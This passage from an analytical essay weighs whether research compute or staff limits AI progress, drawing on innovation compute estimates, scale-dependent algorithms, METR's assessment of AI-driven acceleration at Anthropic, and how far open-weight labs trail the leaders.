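| Grouped query attention, which saves memory | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1,500 |
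| Chinchilla scaling laws, for dividing compute between model size and data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 84,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention, which also saves memory | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 | 125,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | 309,000 |

The experiments in the Transformer paper would take eight H100s about four hours. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He concludes that such caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

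His table only partly supports the hardware estimate. It lists hardware for 23 of the 36 innovations, and 14 of those needed no more than eight H100s. Of the 13 with no hardware listed, ten used at least 10^22 operations, which would take eight H100s six weeks, and six of those ten would take more than a year. The two caps also rule out different ideas. Some methods for spreading training across many GPUs took very little computation to test, but one needed hardware as fast as about 480 H100s. Only about a third of the 36 innovations clearly fit under both caps.

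The number of operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used a negligible amount. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used the equivalent of at least 53,000 H100-hours, which is about nine months of work for eight H100s or two days for a thousand. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. Researchers may not have needed all this compute, since those with faster hardware tended to use more operations, and some could presumably have managed with smaller experiments.

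The biggest omission from these figures is failed attempts. If DeepSeek had tried 20 ideas on the scale of multi-head latent attention to find one that worked, that success would have taken 2.5 million H100-hours, or three and a half months on 1,000 GPUs. Papers rarely mention such failures, and Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out how common they are. He also leaves out most of the later work showing that the ideas still helped in larger models, and everything that closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret.

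### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Barnett's count weights every innovation equally, although some improved models far more than others. The size of an improvement can also depend on how much compute a lab has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined this by trying to account for an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

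The researchers first trained small Transformers with one modern improvement removed at a time. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together with the switch from the earlier LSTM design to the Transformer, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain in compute efficiency in small models. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so their effects partly overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and measured their loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text. Part of the loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. Ten times the compute cut the avoidable part by 19 percent in Transformers and 14 percent in LSTMs, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. They estimated by extrapolation that switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss about 77-fold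 at 2017 compute levels, and that switching to an early version of the Transformer reduced it about 350-fold at 2023 levels.

A method that improves faster with compute can look useless in a small test. Suppose a new method improves as fast as the Transformer and the old one as slowly as the LSTM. If the two are equally good in a run of one GPU-hour, that run will show no advantage for the new method.

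| GPU-hours with the old method | GPU-hours the new method needs to match it | Compute saved by the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.036 | none (needs 3.6 times as much) |
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 100 | 28 | 3.6-fold |
| 10,000 | 760 | 13-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 21,000 | 48-fold |

The method does harm at 0.01 GPU-hours and has no benefit at one GPU-hour, but it saves 98 percent of the compute at a million GPU-hours. A small lab that doesn't do large runs may miss the idea, though it would also gain much less from it.

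Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes. These are the switch to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The total gain is about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels, but only around 20-fold for runs of 10^16 operations.

The large estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate from models with at most about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to runs tens of thousands of times larger. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter shifts the total gain from 3,360-fold to anywhere between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they tuned Transformers.

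The 2024 estimate was based on hundreds of published models, and in that analysis changes in slope contributed almost nothing. But newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate a better slope from steady improvement over time. Gundlach and colleagues measured the slopes directly by training both designs under the same conditions. Their results therefore support the existence of the effect more strongly than the 350-fold estimate of its size.

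Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show what the effect could mean for a lab:

capability = min(algorithm quality, training compute) × training compute

If algorithm quality is 10 and training compute is 1, capability is 1, and better algorithms don't raise it. With the same algorithms, raising compute to 10 raises capability to 100. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that past ideas may have favoured large training runs because labs expected their compute to keep growing and looked for ideas that would suit it. Researchers who didn't expect more compute might have found more ideas that help small models.

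Scale-dependent gains also make it harder to use algorithmic efficiency to measure research speed. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that use the same algorithms every year but more compute. All of them include mixture of experts, which halves the compute needed at any size. Their efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against plain Transformers. A lab can therefore appear to be making steady discoveries when it is only training larger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the influence of scale-dependent algorithms as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress would fail without limits on compute.

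### Extrapolating from small runs

Labs can often detect a better slope without doing a large run. A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as compute grows:

loss = unavoidable loss + A × compute^(−α)

Here A is a constant and α (alpha) is the slope, which was 0.093 for the Transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. Avoidable loss plotted against compute on logarithmic scales forms a straight line, which researchers can extend to larger runs. In the example above, the new method needs 3.6 times as much compute as the old one at 0.01 GPU-hours, 1.9 times as much at 0.1, and the same amount at one. The trend is clear after less than three GPU-hours of tests. Forethought's Tom Davidson thinks labs may be able to extrapolate this way from ever smaller fractions of their compute, in which case they would not need near-frontier experiments.

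However, small errors in the slope become large errors in the prediction. If the researchers misjudge the difference between the two slopes by a quarter, their predicted saving at 100 GPU-hours will be between 2.8-fold and 4.5-fold, which is still a useful estimate. At a million GPU-hours, the prediction ranges from 23-fold to 91-fold.

In the best-known failure of small experiments, which misled the field, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI inferred in 2020 that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla project found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Later studies traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's models, a miscount of their parameters and an unsuitable training schedule. By the formula of Gundlach and colleagues, the two rules give equally good models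 at 10^19 operations, or about eight H100-hours. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, or about 10,000 H100-hours, a lab following Kaplan's rule needs 3.7 times as much compute as one following Chinchilla's to train an equally good model.

Poor tuning is a more common problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that small models are unusually sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. A trend across badly tuned models may reflect the settings more than the idea under test. The paper proposes exploring the settings thoroughly on small models, where each run takes little compute, and using simple rules to carry them over to larger models.

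Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that comparing datasets by training small models with identical settings can give misleading results. Researchers often choose a dataset this way, but then tune the settings to the data for the full-sized run, so a dataset can do badly in the small runs just because the shared settings don't suit it. Lowering the learning rate in the small runs largely fixed the problem across 23 ways of preparing data, and the rankings then agreed closely with those from fully tuned larger models. Labs whose engineers know about this effect can therefore get more reliable results from the same GPUs.

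Rankings can also reverse when the size of the model changes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that repeating a limited set of training data 36 times worked better than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 worked better at 80 million. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the best methods of selecting data for a model with 1.5 billion parameters mostly stayed competitive at 7 billion. But one method that had trailed the best by six points was almost level with it in the larger model, and another dropped from third place to fifth.

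Loss is also easier to predict than ability, because it usually falls smoothly as models grow, whereas some abilities appear abruptly. Researchers can't use small models that lack an ability to find out which method will improve it. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that small runs alone can never establish whether their results hold for larger models, so researchers have to check with larger runs.

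A shortage of GPUs hurts most at these checks. Suppose a lab has 40,000 GPU-hours. It can test 1,000 ideas for 10 GPU-hours each, the best 100 for 100 hours, the best ten for 1,000 hours and the best one for 10,000. A lab with 4,000 GPU-hours can start with 100 ideas and test one of them for 1,000 hours. That leaves it with 1,000 GPU-hours, so it would need the leftovers from ten such rounds to run one 10,000-hour test. Even the larger lab can miss good ideas. If a new method matches the old one only at 100 GPU-hours, it needs almost twice as much compute as the old one in the 10-hour test, and both labs will discard it unless someone compares the slopes.

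## What lab researchers report, and how AI agents change effective headcount

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg explained to The Information, a technology news site, why researchers were leaving other labs for Meta. He said people he had hired for other parts of the company used to ask how large their role would be, whereas AI researchers wanted "the least number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs". Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg says OpenAI and Anthropic researchers are flocking to Meta's AI* quotes him calling the most compute per researcher "definitely a strategic advantage", both for the work and for attracting the best people.

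Zuckerberg had an interest in saying so. Meta was reportedly offering researchers at rival labs up to $100 million, and it is more flattering to Meta if they moved for GPUs than for money. He also had to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Fortune (2025) reported that, around Meta's quarterly results later that month, he praised his "elite, talent-dense team" while the finance chief forecast another large rise in spending. His account of what researchers ask for is still believable because it fits the disputes over compute at OpenAI.

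Researchers' desire for more GPUs doesn't measure how much more they would achieve with them. No published survey appears to have asked lab researchers how much slower they would be with a tenth of their compute, or how much faster with twice as many colleagues. The nearest substitute is a study by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees.

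*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two of the answers. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of a later analysis, quotes a researcher who felt limited only by "ideas & compute", and no longer by code. Fifteen people at one company are a small sample, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. But their answers suggest that AI agents have changed which shortages researchers notice.

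### Engineers who bring no GPUs

Effective headcount is the number of people a lab would need to do the same work without AI. It has grown quickly because AI now writes most of the leading labs' code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Agents add engineering labor without adding GPUs for experiments, and running them takes inference compute.

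The larger lab in the opening example had 500 researchers and engineers sharing 40,000 research GPUs, or 80 each. Suppose agents let each person do the work of four, but use 5,000 of those GPUs. The lab now has an effective headcount of 2,000 and 35,000 GPUs for experiments, or 17.5 per effective researcher. That is still 70 per actual employee, but each employee can come up with experiments four times as fast.

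AI agents can use little compute themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. OpenAI's staff, by comparison, cost about $500 an hour in 2024, assuming $1.5 billion for 1,500 people who each worked 2,000 hours. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where testing takes large experiments.

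Agents can also save GPU time. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Most of a lab's research code probably has less room for improvement than 52-fold. ByteDance's engineers, for example, gained at most 1.58-fold on their large training runs. If agents could speed up all of a lab's research code 52-fold, they would be worth far more than any plausible purchase of GPUs.

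Counting agents is a poor way to estimate effective headcount. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every employee hour. That doesn't multiply the company's effective headcount by seven, because an agent can spend an hour on something that would take a person five minutes or a week. When an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

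Making researchers four times as fast would help a lab more than quadrupling their number, because dividing work among more people makes it less efficient. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test of such a speed-up. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having no AI but technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the article, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was helping that much in spring 2026.

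### What staff surveys and trials measure

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

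By October, staff were reporting that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. These answers came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

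Controlled trials have found much smaller gains. In METR's first trial, in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a later METR study that found programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks those figures are too low, because participants had to do some of the work without AI, and people who expected it to help them were therefore less likely to take part.

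In METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant used an AI model and had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gain over having no AI should be larger, since Opus 4.6 presumably helped too. But the pilot covered only one task with an easily measured goal, and it measured how much working time a better model saves a person, which may differ from how much sooner a lab gets its result.

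The trials and the surveys don't contradict each other as sharply as the figures of 1.2 and 12 suggest, because the programmers in the earlier trials had weaker models than Anthropic's staff had in October 2026, and many of the keenest AI users chose not to take part. But self-reports are probably too high, because people have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI. The programmers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

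People may also count work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If Anthropic would never have assigned an engineer to the fixes for that long, they were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time on its most important projects. The wording of the March poll was meant to exclude this kind of work, which is one reason to trust it more than the Slack polls.

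The largest difference is between a person's speed and the lab's. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in an afternoon instead of one may well feel ten times as productive, but the experiments still need GPUs, and all ten may fail.

### How much faster the whole lab has become

METR tried to measure Anthropic's rate of progress directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

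The benchmark scores alone rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic's rather slow progress before late 2025 may also exaggerate the increase. METR's confidence in a doubling came partly from other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted, saying it could help competitors.

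Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up, so the company has a reason to report a lower figure, whereas its employees may enjoy reporting a high one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. After reading both versions, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

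METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, infers from this that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. This estimate is no more reliable than METR's guess. It was far above what forecasters had expected. Even the most aggressive version of the project's own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November, and Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

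### Why a lab speeds up less than its staff

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for a lab to progress twice as fast, its staff must work much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra progress has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms previously supplied a fraction *s* of progress, they must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. That is three times as fast if algorithms supplied half of progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra's range is also about 2.5 to 3.

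Better algorithms in turn require both staff and research compute. The elasticity of substitution between the two determines how much faster the staff must become. The table uses Whitfill and Wu's research-effort formula, with equal weights on staff and compute, no penalty for parallel work, and research compute that also grows no faster than before.

| Elasticity of substitution | Staff speed-up needed for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast | Staff speed-up needed for 3 times as fast |
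|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 26 |

Cotra assumes an elasticity of 1. She estimates that staff would have to work four to nine times as fast, a range that reflects uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI. She then raises the estimate to about ten times, because a faster lab also uses up its easiest ideas sooner.

She notes that 10 is close to the 12 that staff reported on Slack. The agreement suggests that staff can feel 12 times faster at a lab whose models improve only twice as fast, without either figure being wrong. But it is weak support for her model, because a twelvefold speed-up of staff also fits an elasticity of 0.7, and emoji polls can't distinguish 12 from 6.

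For the same reason, faster coding helps less than faster research staff. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so even if an agent writes code ten times as fast, the researcher still has to choose the question and interpret the answer. When the run takes up most of the cycle, as in the earlier example with 50 GPUs, even much faster staff save little time.

AI is also starting to help with the rest of the job. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. The results show improvement from one model to the next, but not that the models have better judgement than researchers,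 because the sample only included moments when people had chosen badly.

### Whether compute is becoming the bottleneck

Once staff work faster, a lab gains more from each extra GPU it gives them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would therefore have shifted a lot more compute to research, and that METR credited AI with gains that partly came from those GPUs. He borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

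software progress ∝ staff^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here "staff" includes the work of AI agents. If AI makes staff ten times as productive and the lab responds by using ten times the research compute it otherwise would have, progress rises tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, 55 percent of that rise comes from staff and 45 percent from compute. Dividing METR's 80 percent in the same proportion attributes 44 percent of Anthropic's speed-up to AI and 36 percent to research compute.

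This would also lower Cotra's estimate. If research compute had risen to 2.5 times its earlier trend, staff would need to be only 2.5 times as productive for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, whatever the elasticity.

Tadepalli's argument is weakest where he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a lab can give experiments more GPUs while its training runs grow at their usual rate. However, Anthropic's customers were competing for the same chips, and its revenue was growing much faster than its spending on compute. If research compute had only doubled relative to its trend while staff became ten times as productive, staff would account for 80 percent of the combined effect. Tadepalli also accepts a related objection, mentioned in Barlark's summary, that each additional GPU may cost more than the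 last. His figure for compute's share is therefore better read as an upper estimate than a central one.

Figures on how Anthropic divides its compute would help settle this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that labs should publish, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

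In these accounts, staff agree that writing code has stopped being the main limit, but they disagree about what has replaced it. *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) quotes Fiona Fung, who manages the teams behind Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, as saying on a podcast that "coding is no longer the bottleneck". Her teams build software for customers, so her experience may not apply to people who train models. The researcher in Barlark's summary named ideas and compute as the main limits.

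Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the limit instead. Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees now spend time building tools to keep track of agents, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise. These findings cover the whole company, including sales and legal staff, who need no GPUs for experiments. A research team may face both limits at once, with more promising ideas than its GPUs can test and more finished experiments than its members can check.

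Compute may remain a limit for longer than human checking. Better models can take over some of the checking, and Anthropic already uses Claude to review every proposed change to its code. They can also choose experiments that need less compute, but they can't remove the need for large experiments. If agents keep improving faster than labs add GPUs, compute should therefore become the tighter limit.

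According to Barlark's summary, METR foresaw no significant shortage of compute for experiments at Anthropic over the next 12 months. This forecast is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Tadepalli attributes the lack of a shortage to Anthropic's ability to add research compute as its staff get faster. A lab with the same agents but no money for more GPUs would run short of compute much sooner.

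## Comparing labs with many GPUs and labs with few

If research compute limits progress, labs with few GPUs should fall behind labs with many. Comparing real labs is a rough test of this, because their compute differs at least tenfold but they also differ in many other ways. The richest labs can outbid the others for researchers, and labs with many users can learn from how people use their products. Some labs want the most capable model possible, while others want a cheap one or one that improves an existing business. Labs behind the frontier can also copy the leaders, which have less to learn from them. And good models attract customers and investors, so having many GPUs may be a result of fast research as well as a cause.

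Small differences in compute between labs are weak evidence of how compute affects research speed. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. DeepMind had about a third more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but the errors in both estimates are large enough to reverse that order. Such errors are less likely to account for a tenfold gap.

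### Three ways to make up for a tenfold gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether compute-poor labs like these could compensate by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps compute-poor labs more than compute-rich ones.

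Epoch AI thinks labs with many GPUs probably invent faster than labs with few, because they can test more ideas at scale, gain more from methods whose savings grow with compute, and pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and still about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. Scarcity does give a lab reasons to invent, since a risky design costs less to try when the training run is small. DeepSeek developed both multi-head latent attention and a cheaper form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

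Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This is weak evidence about how GPU access affects research. The original Transformer experiments needed very little compute, so Google may have developed the Transformer first because it employed the right people.

Copying clearly works to some extent. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of the release of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing only the outline of its design. RoseTTAFold scored 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90 percent, and took about half as much compute to train. Several labs also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with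 a tenth of o1's compute, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

Even a lab that learned a rival's methods on the day of release might need three months to train a model with them, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs, so they still need to run experiments even if they copy other labs' methods. The leading labs also learn from others, by reading DeepSeek's papers and hiring researchers from smaller labs and universities.

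Training on a stronger model's output is the most promising of the three. AI companies call this distillation. Strictly, the term means training a small model to match the probabilities a larger one assigns to all possible next tokens, which outsiders usually can't see. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from its R1 model, about 4 billion tokens, to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives their scores on competition mathematics (AIME), easier mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

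| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The model with 7 billion parameters keeps 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 percent on GPQA. Estimates of how much compute distillation saves therefore depend heavily on the test. For these models, Epoch AI finds a severalfold saving on GPQA and a more than hundredfold saving on MATH. Evidence from wider sets of tests is more limited. Olmo 3, an open model, matched or beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of the method used to train it.

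The supply of examples for distillation is probably not the main constraint. If each of MiniMax's exchanges with Claude averaged about 10,000 tokens, the company could have collected more than 100 billion tokens, at least 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Anthropic made the same accusation against DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot. But distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks and less well elsewhere, and a lab that uses distillation usually still needs large-scale reinforcement learning to achieve good reasoning. The leading labs can also choose not to release their best models.

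Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it, and that invention and copying don't favour compute-poor labs enough to close the rest. It calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would change this conclusion.

### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can be used to test this argument because most of the best ones come from Chinese labs with relatively little compute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the date when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

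The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag at launch would be 52 days if counted to 23 October, when customers could first use Kimi through Moonshot's own service. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on launch day the model scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in that index, so new progress by the leaders may not explain all of the difference.

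Averages over many releases are more reliable than a single model's best result. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months. The choice of tests changes the estimate by more than that one-month difference. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark, which makes their models look better than they are.

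The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Together, these increase the frontier's effective compute 12- to 15-fold a year. A lab with the same algorithms and a tenth of the training compute would therefore be roughly ten to eleven months behind, so a lab with that shortage that trails by less has made up part of it.

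A three-month lag corresponds to a shortfall of only about twofold, so the follower would have made up a factor of about five, which is close to what Epoch AI expected. A lag of eight to ten months corresponds to a shortfall of five- to almost tenfold, so the follower would have made up a factor of two at most. Public benchmarks therefore suggest that compute-poor labs have closed much of the gap, while private benchmarks suggest they have closed little of it. The calculation also assumes that Moonshot has a tenth of the leaders' compute, which is a guess based on other Chinese labs.

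Moonshot seems to be short of GPUs. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A lab in that position can protect its research compute by turning customers away, and publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own GPUs. A GPU shortage may therefore hurt a lab's business well before it slows the lab's research.

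### Why followers can keep pace with fewer experiments

A constant lag means the follower's models improve as fast as the leader's, but the follower may be doing much less research. Suppose a leading lab tests 20 ideas at 100,000 GPU-hours each and finds one that works. A rival that learns which idea worked can reproduce it in two tests of the same size, one to get the details right and one to confirm the result. The rival can then adopt improvements as fast as the leader finds them, with a tenth of the research compute.

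If the leader then kept its methods secret, the rival would have to search for improvements itself. At the same success rate, it would find one for every ten the leader found. The short lag therefore shows how few resources a lab needs to follow another, but it is weak evidence of how fast the lab could find improvements alone.

Followers seem to be catching up sooner, but the leaders are also releasing models more often. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into eras, each of which begins when a closed lab makes a large advance that others then copy. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the current era of AI agents, one took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. Meanwhile, the leaders went from a release every 120 days in the reasoning era to one every 51 days in the agent era. Followers are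 therefore no closer when the gap is measured in the leaders' releases, because the leaders had time for about two further releases before followers matched the first reasoning model and almost three before they matched Opus 4.5.

Comparing public release dates can also understate a leader's advantage. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training its restricted Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released the related Fable 5 to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, matched Fable 5's score 175 days after that release. Ergo's lag would be 289 days if counted from the end of training at Anthropic. Amazon must have tested Ergo before releasing it too, so the true difference is between 175 and 289 days.

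Benchmark scores also miss some differences in everyday use. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they and their coworkers at the research firm SemiAnalysis prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around the model is better. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may also gain from training directly on users' feedback, an advantage that depends as much on customers as on GPUs.

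### Meta's Llama 4 and its new team

Meta fell behind despite having plenty of GPUs. At the end of 2024, its AI lab had about as much compute as Anthropic, but its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, was not good enough to release.

*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) traces the failure to several technical decisions. To save memory, Meta divided long texts into blocks, and in most of the model's layers a token at the start of a block couldn't draw on anything before it. This probably damaged the model's reasoning whenever an argument ran past the end of a block. Patel and colleagues believe Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have revealed the problem.

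During the run, Meta also changed the rule that decides which parts of the model process each token, which left Behemoth worse than if Meta had used the second rule from the start. The engineers also switched the training data from public collections of web pages to pages gathered by Meta's own software, then struggled to clean them and remove duplicates. Meta added some design choices to the model without testing their effects separately, and no leader chose among several competing research directions.

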